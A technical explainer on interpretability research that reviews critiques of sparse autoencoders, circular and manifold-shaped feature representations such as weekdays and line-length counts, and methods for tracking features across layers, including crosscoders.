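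In the second experiment, they trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which suggests that latents in wide dictionaries aren't basic units either. This result isn't decisive, because a model could have a genuine "Einstein" feature whose direction lies near those of related concepts. But together the two experiments are good evidence that no single width gives the right list of features.

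Other critics question the scores that make SAEs look successful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, yet in many settings the SAE latents got labelling scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because a random network still preserves which word it received, and a label such as "fires on the word 'contract'" is easy to confirm.

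The latents did differ, though: in the trained models, those at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. So a latent that fires on a single word is weak evidence of anything the model learned, even if its labelling score is perfect. A latent that fires on commas in French text but not in English text is much better evidence.

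Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, and in another they couldn't move at all. The paper's headline is that such baselines match fully trained SAEs, but that is mostly true of the first version:

| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Fully trained | Near random start | Fixed at random start |
|---|---|---|---|
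| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Latents kept "near" their starting directions also had plenty of room to learn, because the rule only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A latent that starts out perpendicular to the direction for French can still turn until its similarity with that direction is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

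The fixed version is the fairer comparison, and it does clearly worse on both tests in the table. But it tied with a fully trained SAE, at 0.70, on a test that classifies texts using the single best latent. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often fit by chance, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that an SAE found real features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones. Yet all four types explained 71% of the variance, which shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, but their artificial data may be harder in one respect because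 it is more crowded. It has about 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that on labelled tasks, ordinary probes match or beat classifiers built from SAE latents. This is a strong argument for trying a probe before an SAE when detecting a property that someone can already label, such as whether a text is French. The model's own MLP neurons are another simpler alternative to SAE latents, as Arora and colleagues showed.

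The best argument for SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to label. In one Qwen-Scope example, a Qwen3 model began answering an English prompt in English but switched to Chinese halfway through. The researchers ranked latents by how active they were on the bad answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. This demonstrates a causal effect, which labelling scores don't measure. But one example doesn't show how often the method works, and a direction found with labelled data might have worked as well.

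Two papers partly answer some of the criticism. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained. The new dictionaries were more stable and explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models from different families, each with about a billion weights. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The training rewards agreement between the models, so the agreement proves little. It is more impressive that labels written for the shared latents also worked for the individual models, because the training didn't reward that.

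However, Zhang and Wang's survey of more than 600 SAEs found that the quarter of latents that account for the most activation had slightly worse labels than the rest. Their labels scored 61.8% on the ranking test, against 64.1% for the rest and about 17% for guessing. These latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Both problems matter because these latents tend to dominate an explanation of what the model did. The gap in label quality was absent in the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs (a Gated SAE separates whether a latent fires from how strongly).

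There doesn't seem to be one true list of features, but latents are better than random. A latent is a good candidate for something the model uses if it reappears across seeds, fires reliably on new text and changes the output as predicted, but a good label alone isn't enough to make it one.

The unstable latents may not be pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy a similar region of activation space in every dictionary, though their individual directions differ. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another. Some overlap is guaranteed because the region is large, with an effective dimension roughly 60% that of the whole space. But if a feature fills a plane instead of a line, an SAE can cover that plane with many different sets of directions, and training with different seeds may produce different sets.

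## Checking whether one direction is enough

The "French" feature in the earlier examples needs only one number, for how strongly French is present, so one direction can represent it. The days of the week form a cycle, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Tuesday is, but a line from Monday to Sunday puts Sunday furthest from Monday. Arranging the days in a circle keeps all neighboring days equally close, but requires two dimensions.

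### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a model spaces the days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, between neighbours.

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
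| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding days is now a rotation. "Five days after Thursday" starts at 154.3 degrees and turns by 5 × 51.4, or 257.1 degrees, to reach 411.4 degrees. That is the same angle as 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday, so the week wraps around without any extra step.

A sparse autoencoder could cover the plane with latents along the two axes, but Tuesday would then activate two of them, at 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of 1.4. A dedicated "Tuesday" latent would need an activation of only 1, so the L1 penalty favours seven latents, one per day. Each would get a good label, but the labels wouldn't show that the days form a circle, and "add five days" would become seven separate rules, such as "Thursday becomes Tuesday".

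Using single directions also causes problems in experiments. Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along Monday's direction, so that value can't be used to distinguish them. Deleting that direction damages the other days too, leaving Tuesday at (0, 0.78) and Wednesday at (0, 0.97), which differ only in strength.

### Features that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition of features that really need several dimensions. They treat a feature as a function that turns an input into a vector. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the vector into two parts, a and b, in one of these ways:

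- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
- Mixture: the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. An example is "breed of dog", if each breed has its own direction.

If neither is possible, the feature is irreducible. Points spread all the way around a circle are irreducible because one coordinate always limits what the other can be. Strictly speaking, seven exact points on a circle are reducible, since a line can be drawn through any two of them, and those two then form a group with b = 0.

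Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. For two dimensions, their separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. In the weekday example, that share is 2/7, or about 29%.

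To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They plotted the rebuilt activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

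They then tested questions such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles and still can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token naming the day or month. They moved the activation to another day's or month's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the test shows that the circle is sufficient once the rest of the layer's information is removed, and the model may not normally compute with it.

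### A circle that the model doesn't rotate

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from copying part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition prompt. When the question is "six months after August", the model then tends to output 14 or, oddly, 114. The copying worked in over 60% of cases and never made the model output a month. It also worked for some questions that the model gets wrong. For example, the activation copied from "twenty months after October" can produce 30, the correct sum, so the model seems to fail only at turning 30 into a month.

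The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question. A circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that token until layers 22–25. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The number 14 sits at 144 degrees on the circle of period 10, because its last digit is 4, and at 288 degrees on the circle of period 5. Circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 24.

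This is compatible with the intervention results of Engels and colleagues, although the two papers tested different models. Moving "August" to another place on the month circle changes the number that later layers read from it, and so changes the answer, even if no layer rotates the circle.

### Counting characters in a line

The best example of a model computing with a curve comes from a humbler task. Much of the text that models train on has line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface.)

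The model stores the character count along several directions, even though a linear probe predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

Ten latents together cover this curve. One fires when the count is about 35–55, another when it is about 45–65, and latents for higher counts cover wider ranges. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much more at line breaks than elsewhere. Replacing the activations in that subspace with their average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

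To detect the end of a line, attention heads compare the current count with the line width, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. A head scores an earlier position by multiplying both vectors by learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. If each quantity lay on a line, the score would be proportional to count × width, which doesn't show whether the two are close. On a circle, the head can rotate the count forward a little, so that the score is highest when the rotated count lines up with the width. The table uses a made-up circle with 2 degrees per character and a rotation of 10 degrees, or five characters.

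| Count | Width | Characters left | Score on a line | Score on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 80 | 35 | 3,600 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 80 | 5 | 6,000 | 1.00 |

With the linear representation, text with 35 characters left on its line scores higher than text with five left, while with the circular representation, the score is highest whenever five characters are left, whatever the line width.

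The real heads do something close to this. Before a head applies its matrices, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two numbers are equal. Afterwards, the highest similarity is almost 1, and it occurs when the count is slightly below the width. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

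The extra dimensions also help with precision, because on a single line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a very wide range of lengths.

This mechanism would be hard to see one latent at a time. The first clue was a link from a latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" to one for "the current count is 35–50". With ten latents for each quantity, a head would have 100 such links, each with its own strength, and you can see the simple rule behind them only after putting both families of latents in order. Gurnee and colleagues call this complication a "complexity tax", but they say they probably couldn't have found the mechanism without latents. Their earlier attempts with probes and patching failed because they were looking for single directions and for the wrong quantities.

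Dictionaries seem to fragment other curves too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing curves for concepts such as temperature and colour took many more latents than the curves have dimensions. They suggest this fragmentation is one reason different seeds give different dictionaries.

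### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a curve is the real unit, the points on it between the known values should also have meaning. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer and moved the activation along it at layer 28. The model's answer shifted steadily from one day to the next. When they moved the activation along a straight line between two days instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In the worked example, the halfway point on the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the middle of the circle, where there is no day.

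In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the smoothness comes from intervening so close to the output. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the gaps between neighbouring days might represent, starting with the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Monday towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large move outside the circle's plane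 changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because it mostly moved the activation towards the circle's centre.

This is good evidence that the weekday circle is seven separate states arranged in a ring. It is much weaker evidence about character counts or colours, because weekdays are discrete.

### Still linear, or the wrong unit?

Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in a wider sense. Each circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and a later layer can read a position in it with two dot products instead of one. The circles are therefore evidence against the claim that each feature is a single direction, but not against the claim that layers read features linearly.

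Some researchers doubt that the circles are single features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work that produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers geometric structure from how strongly a set of month latents fire, without using their directions, but its researchers picked the latents by hand.

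A circle may also reflect the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and proved that this pattern produces circles in word embeddings (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the proof to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026).

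The line-counting heads are the strongest evidence that single directions can be the wrong unit, because their computation acts on the whole curve. Other evidence is more mixed. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of steering four models towards six concepts, such as animals and years. Subspaces that needn't pass through zero worked better than single directions, but much of the gain came from their starting point rather than the extra dimensions.

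Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only to make its number circles tidier, without training it on correct answers. Accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. But copying the tidier circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that affects accuracy.

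The unit of analysis should suit the task. One direction may be enough to detect mentions of Monday, but explaining how a model counts characters requires the whole curve that represents the count.

### How to check a real feature

1. Average the activations for each value of the feature and find the principal components of the averages. If one component explains nearly all the variance, a single direction is probably enough. An accurate linear probe doesn't settle it, as the character counts show.
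2. Without labels, group the latents by decoder direction and also by when they fire. Neighbouring days in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and Monday and Thursday have −0.90, so a strict cut-off would leave seven separate latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity failed to group latents for colours, days and temperature, while firing patterns worked. Latents that tile a curve may rarely fire together, so look for pairs that avoid each other as well as pairs that coincide.
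3. Plot the subspace, including components beyond the first two. The circles in GPT-2 were usually clearest in the second and third, because the first tracked overall strength. To remove the effect of context, put each of the seven days into the same sentence and subtract the average, as Gupta and colleagues did. Seven random points would fall in calendar order around a circle only once in 360 tries, but the statistics of text can produce that order even if the model never uses it.
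4. Move the activation along the curve, at an early layer as well as a late one. Compare the effect with a straight path between the same endpoints and with changes in a random subspace of the same size. Leave the rest of the activation alone in one version and set it to its average in another. If only the second version works, the model may also hold the information elsewhere.
5. Test the proposed calculation at the layer where it should happen. If Llama-3.1-8B rotated the month circle, its activation at layer 18 should have carried "February" into the addition prompt, and what came out was 14.

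## Finding the same feature in several layers

SAEs trained at layers 20 and 21 might each have a "French" latent. The simplest explanation is that both latents describe a single vector, which passed through layer 21 unchanged. But layer 21 could also have erased that vector and written a new one, or the two latents could respond to different properties that usually occur together. To test these explanations, researchers first need to find such pairs among tens of thousands of latents. They either train a separate SAE at each layer and match the latents afterwards, or train one dictionary on many layers at once.

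### Matching latents by when they fire

An SAE's latents come in an arbitrary order, so latent 512 at layer 20 has nothing to do with latent 512 at layer 21. One way to match latents across layers is to run a lot of text through the model and look for pairs that fire on the same tokens.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for matching features across the layers of GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in neighbouring layers across 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed on if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. Latents for panic met this threshold at every step from layer 0 to layer 6. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no match this close, and the share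 rose to 80% in later layers.

That doesn't mean GPT-2 discards half its features at every layer. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds also fail to share many of their latents, so some latents would lack a match even if the next layer did nothing. A lower cut-off would also produce more matches. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by having a person judge whether pairs of automatic labels meant the same thing.

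The researchers checked whether the missing features were still in the next layer's residual stream but absent from its SAE. They measured how much of the activation that this SAE failed to reconstruct lay along the direction of the earlier layer's latent. They found no sign of the missing features there, but this check would miss any feature whose direction had changed between layers.

Some latents seem to combine latents from earlier layers. In layer 2, a latent for Estonia fired almost only on tokens where two layer 1 latents were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, which looks like an AND. Another layer 2 latent, for the word "currently", fired almost every time either of two layer 1 latents for ongoing situations did, which looks like an OR. Neither pattern fully establishes the rule, because the Estonia latent might stay off on some tokens where both of its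 inputs are active, and the "currently" latent might fire on some where neither of its inputs is.

Other latents became more specialised with depth. A layer 2 latent fired on "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 specialised in evidence in court. The model may have computed the context between those layers. Or the layer 4 dictionary may just have used several latents for a feature that the layer 2 dictionary represented with one.

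### Matching latents by direction

Comparing decoder directions requires only the SAE weights and no text. The simplest version matches each latent to the latent in the other layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Balcells and colleagues tried this early on and dropped it as unpromising, but other researchers have built on it.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched all the latents in two layers at once. They searched for the one-to-one pairing, or permutation, that minimises the total squared distance between partners:

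Σᵢ |dᵢ − e_π(i)|²

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i at one layer, and e_π(i) is the decoder direction of its partner at the next layer. Adding the same sum for the encoder weights made little difference. Choosing the partners is the same kind of problem as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard solvers can handle it.

In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream's activations grow larger with depth, and so do the JumpReLU thresholds of the Gemma Scope SAEs trained on them. To account for this, Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold before matching features across layers, a step they call folding.

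Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and two candidate matches in the next layer. Candidate A has a cosine similarity of 0.85 but a threshold of 10, while candidate B has a similarity of 0.80 and a threshold of 2.2. A is the better match without folding, but folding gives squared distances of 70 for A and 1.8 for B, which makes B much better.

A language model then compared the labels of the matched latents. In the early layers, it rated almost none of the pairs as having the same meaning, and that share began to rise only after layer 10. From layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

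The poor matches in early layers may be due more to the SAEs than to the model. The average number of active latents per token is 141 in layer 2, 59 in layer 3, 125 in layer 4 and 68 in layer 5, and matching worked better between SAEs of similar sparsity. However, the SAEs share a seed, which may have made good matches easier to find. Pairing latents by index gave large errors, so the shared seed did not keep them in the same order.

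Balagansky and colleagues also tried skipping a layer and using the matches to approximate its output. They encoded the activation before the layer, replaced each active latent with its partner, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 on, this hardly hurt the model's predictions. But reconstructing the earlier activation with its own SAE, without any matching, worked at least as well. Most models still work well without a middle layer, so this is weak evidence that the matches are right.

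Another drawback of one-to-one pairing is that it gives every latent a partner, even those with no real counterpart. If a latent splits into three, it can be paired with only one of them.

### Feature flow

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and tried to work out where each latent comes from. They compared each latent in the residual stream after a layer with the latents in the stream before the layer, in the layer's MLP output and in its attention output, and found the highest cosine similarity in each of the three.

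| Similarity with the previous stream | Similarity with the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried on from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed by the block |
| Low | High | Newborn |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Laptev and colleagues checked which of a latent's best matches were active on the same token in real text from Gemma 2 2B. Most often none were, which they attribute to sporadic firing or matching errors. After layer 18, fewer latents had an active match only in the MLP output, and more had one only in the previous stream. Results were broadly similar with SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features, which fits the earlier evidence that they mostly refine predictions.

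The categories are fairly loose. One particle-physics latent at layer 7 had a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its best match in the previous stream. According to the table, it should be newborn, but Laptev and colleagues call it processed. Their thresholds for "high" and "low" vary by layer, and a latent's category can change from token to token.

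To test whether the links are causal, they removed a latent's best match and ran the model again. This switched off the latent much more often than removing one of its five best matches at random, so similarity is a useful guide to causal links. But in most cases they had to remove every active match to switch off the latent.

Chaining the matches gives a flow graph, which traces a latent through the whole model. One graph connects a "London" latent at layer 12 to fashion latents in earlier layers. This may explain why other researchers got text about fashion when they boosted the London latent. But small changes add up over a chain. If every step has a cosine similarity of 0.8 and each change is in a new direction, the first and last latents in a five-step chain have a similarity of 0.33.

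### What cosine similarity misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for causal links, then checked the directions. They studied combinations of three latents in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. On tokens where the first two latents were both active, they subtracted the MLP latent's contribution from the stream and re-encoded the result. They called an effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

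In 88.0% of the 38,125 combinations with strong effects, the target had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both the earlier stream latent and the MLP latent. Even with a cut-off of 0.4, cosine matching would have missed 62.1% of the combinations. Similarity can be low when a target is built from many parts. For example, if its direction is an equal mix of four perpendicular directions, its similarity with each of them is only 0.5.

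However, we can learn little from the 88% figure about features that persist. The experiment removes only what the MLP adds, so a vector that passes through unchanged can't produce a strong effect. The figure was also lower in Gemma-3-4B, at 53.6%, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked combinations there.

A high cosine similarity between the MLP latent and the target is decent evidence of a link, though a low one is poor evidence against it. When the similarity was at least 0.7, 70.2% of combinations had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all combinations.

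### One SAE for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, which avoids having to match latents between layers. They treated each layer's activation as a separate training example, so each latent has the same direction at every layer. Because the residual stream preserves what layers write to it, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

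On any single token, a latent was typically active at just one layer, but over 10 million tokens, the same latent was active at many layers.

They measured this by treating a latent's activations as weights on the layer numbers and calculating the variance of the layer number. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance is 0 on each token and 9 over both, so the single-token variance divided by the overall variance is 0. If the latent were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both tokens, both variances would be 4 and the ratio would be 1. In eight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio was roughly 0.01–0.1.

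This result doesn't show that features vanish after one layer. If the "French" direction rotates by 40 degrees between layers, a different latent may fit it better and activate instead. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for rotation by first passing each layer's activations through the tuned lens. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The tuned lens may not be a good correction, though, since it is trained to predict the model's output.

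The sparsity rule could also make a feature seem to disappear in later layers. Only 32 latents can be active at each layer, so the latent for "French" can drop out of the top 32 when later layers add larger vectors, even if the "French" vector hasn't changed.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can follow a rotating feature, because each latent has a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it like this, where a_l is the activation at layer l:

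f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l a_l + b)

â_l = D_l f + c_l

loss = Σ_l |a_l − â_l|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_l |D_l,i|

Each layer l has its own encoder matrix E_l and decoder matrix D_l, but all layers share one code, f. For each unit of activation, latent i adds the vector D_l,i to the reconstruction of layer l. The length of this vector measures how strongly the latent is represented in that layer. The terms b and c_l are biases.

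If layer 20 stores French along (1, 0) and layer 21 stores it along (0, 1), a single crosscoder latent can use (1, 0) for layer 20 and (0, 1) for layer 21, while Lawson's multi-layer SAE would need two latents. In effect, the multi-layer SAE groups features that share a direction, and the crosscoder groups features that occur on the same tokens. But a crosscoder latent has only one activation per token, so if the French feature first appears at layer 8 on one token and at layer 15 on another, the crosscoder can't show the difference.

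Crosscoders are designed partly to avoid duplicate latents. If two features persist through five layers and another persists through only the last three, separate SAEs for each layer need 13 latents in total, but an ideal crosscoder needs three.

The other motivation for crosscoders is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly represent a feature. Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel. For example, layers 10 and 11 might each add 1.5 units of a French feature. An SAE trained on either MLP's output would find only half of the feature, while a crosscoder trained on both could find all of it.

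Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Many had substantial length at most or even all layers. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents kept nearly the same direction, while at least one changed direction rapidly as it persisted through the whole model.

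A gradual increase in a feature's strength across layers is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also create the feature and the next amplify it. A gradual decline is also ambiguous because they rescaled each layer's activations before training, so a vector that never changed would seem to weaken as the residual stream's norm grew.

They also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Some latents appeared only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. Those in both had a direction in the stream that was only weakly related to their direction in the output. This suggests that MLPs pass on many features without changing their meaning but write them along a new direction, which may explain the drift.

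Crosscoders can also track features over the course of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used them to compare 32 checkpoints of Pythia models and found that most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

### How the sparsity penalty creates or hides persistence

How persistent a crosscoder's features look across layers depends partly on the last term of its loss. This term adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, so a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each of L layers has a penalty of Lλ. Another option is to concatenate the decoder vectors and use the length of the result, which is √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √L in this example and gives a penalty of √L λ.

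| Ways to represent a feature in 16 layers | Penalty with summed lengths | Penalty with joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for all 16 layers | 16λ | 4λ |
| 16 latents, one per layer | 16λ | 16λ |

If the penalty uses summed lengths, merging the layers into one latent doesn't lower it, but frees up 15 latents for other features. If it uses the joint length, merging cuts the penalty by three quarters.

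The joint length can therefore make two unrelated features look like one feature that persists across layers. Suppose feature A occurs at layer 5 and an unrelated feature B occurs at layer 6. B is present in 90% of the cases where A is present, and is never present without A. Both have strength 1, and λ is 0.2. The table shows the average loss over the cases where A is present.

| Latents | Loss with summed lengths | Loss with joint length |
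|---|---|---|
| One for A and one for B | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One merged latent with length 1 in both layers | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Training with the joint length favours the merged latent, even though that latent is wrong whenever A occurs alone. A researcher would see what looks like one feature persisting from layer 5 to layer 6.

Summing the lengths can instead hide a feature that does persist. Suppose the French feature has strength 1 at layer 20 but, after rescaling, only 0.1 at layer 40. Representing it at layer 40 adds 0.1λ, or 0.02, to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the reconstruction error. Training therefore sets the latent's length at layer 40 to zero, and the feature seems to have disappeared. With the joint length, representing the feature fully at layer 40 raises the total length only from 1 to 1.005 and the penalty by 0.001, so the latent keeps most of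 its length there.

Lindsey and colleagues penalized summed lengths in all their experiments. They suggest penalizing the joint length instead when there is no need to find layer-specific latents or to compare the loss with that of separate SAEs. A claim about how many layers features last for would be more convincing if it held under both penalties.

### Do crosscoder latents really use many layers?

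Decoder lengths show which layers a latent helps to rebuild, but they don't show which layers it reads. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and scored each latent's coherence:

coherence = (sum of S_l over all layers) / (largest S_l)

This measure ranges from 1, if one layer accounts for everything, to 8, if all the layers count equally. When S_l was the decoder length at layer l, the average was above 7. When S_l was the relative change in the latent's activation after setting the encoder's input from layer l to zero, the average was about 2.

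Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find cross-layer features. But a low coherence score doesn't show that a feature is confined to a few layers, because the encoder has to read a persistent feature only once. Suppose the French feature has strength 3 in all eight layers. One encoder reads it from layer 5 alone, and another averages all eight. Both give an activation of 3, so with the same decoder they have the same loss, but the latent's coherence is 1 with the first encoder and 8 with the second.

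Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. It builds the weights for all layers from a small set of shared components, and during training it sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability while still requiring the dictionary to rebuild every layer. With both changes, average coherence in Pythia-410M roughly doubled. But training and the coherence test both set a layer's input to zero, so training directly prepares the dictionary for the test. The shared components alone didn't raise coherence.

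Tests on labelled texts are more independent. In Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) over six tasks was 51.2 for the standard crosscoder, 64.8 for separate SAEs, 81.9 for the fmxcoder with only the shared components, and 73.0 when layers were also zeroed during training. In the other three models too, the shared components raised F1 a lot and zeroing layers lowered it, so higher coherence doesn't seem to make latents better at detecting concepts.

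### Training each layer's code to predict the next

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, kept a separate dictionary for each layer but linked them during training. Their method encodes the activation at layer t with 32 active latents and decodes it into a prediction of the activation at layer t + 1. It then encodes that prediction with the next layer's dictionary and compares the result, ẑ(t+1), with the code for the real activation, z(t+1):

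loss = |ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)|²

Training starts at the last layer, whose dictionary learns to match the model's output, and works backwards.

To measure how neatly latents correspond between layers, Kaneko and colleagues took the dot product of each latent's decoder direction with every encoder direction in the next layer. They then calculated what share of the products' total size came from the five largest. In GPT-2 small, this share averaged 49.5% for their method, 34.5% for crosscoders and 20.6% for ordinary SAEs. Their method also scored highest in the other seven models they tested.

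Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training objective. A dictionary trained to predict the next layer's code should have more concentrated links to it, whether or not the model's own features persist. In a control run with the same extra training but without the sparse target, the links were much less concentrated, so the objective seems to produce the concentrated links.

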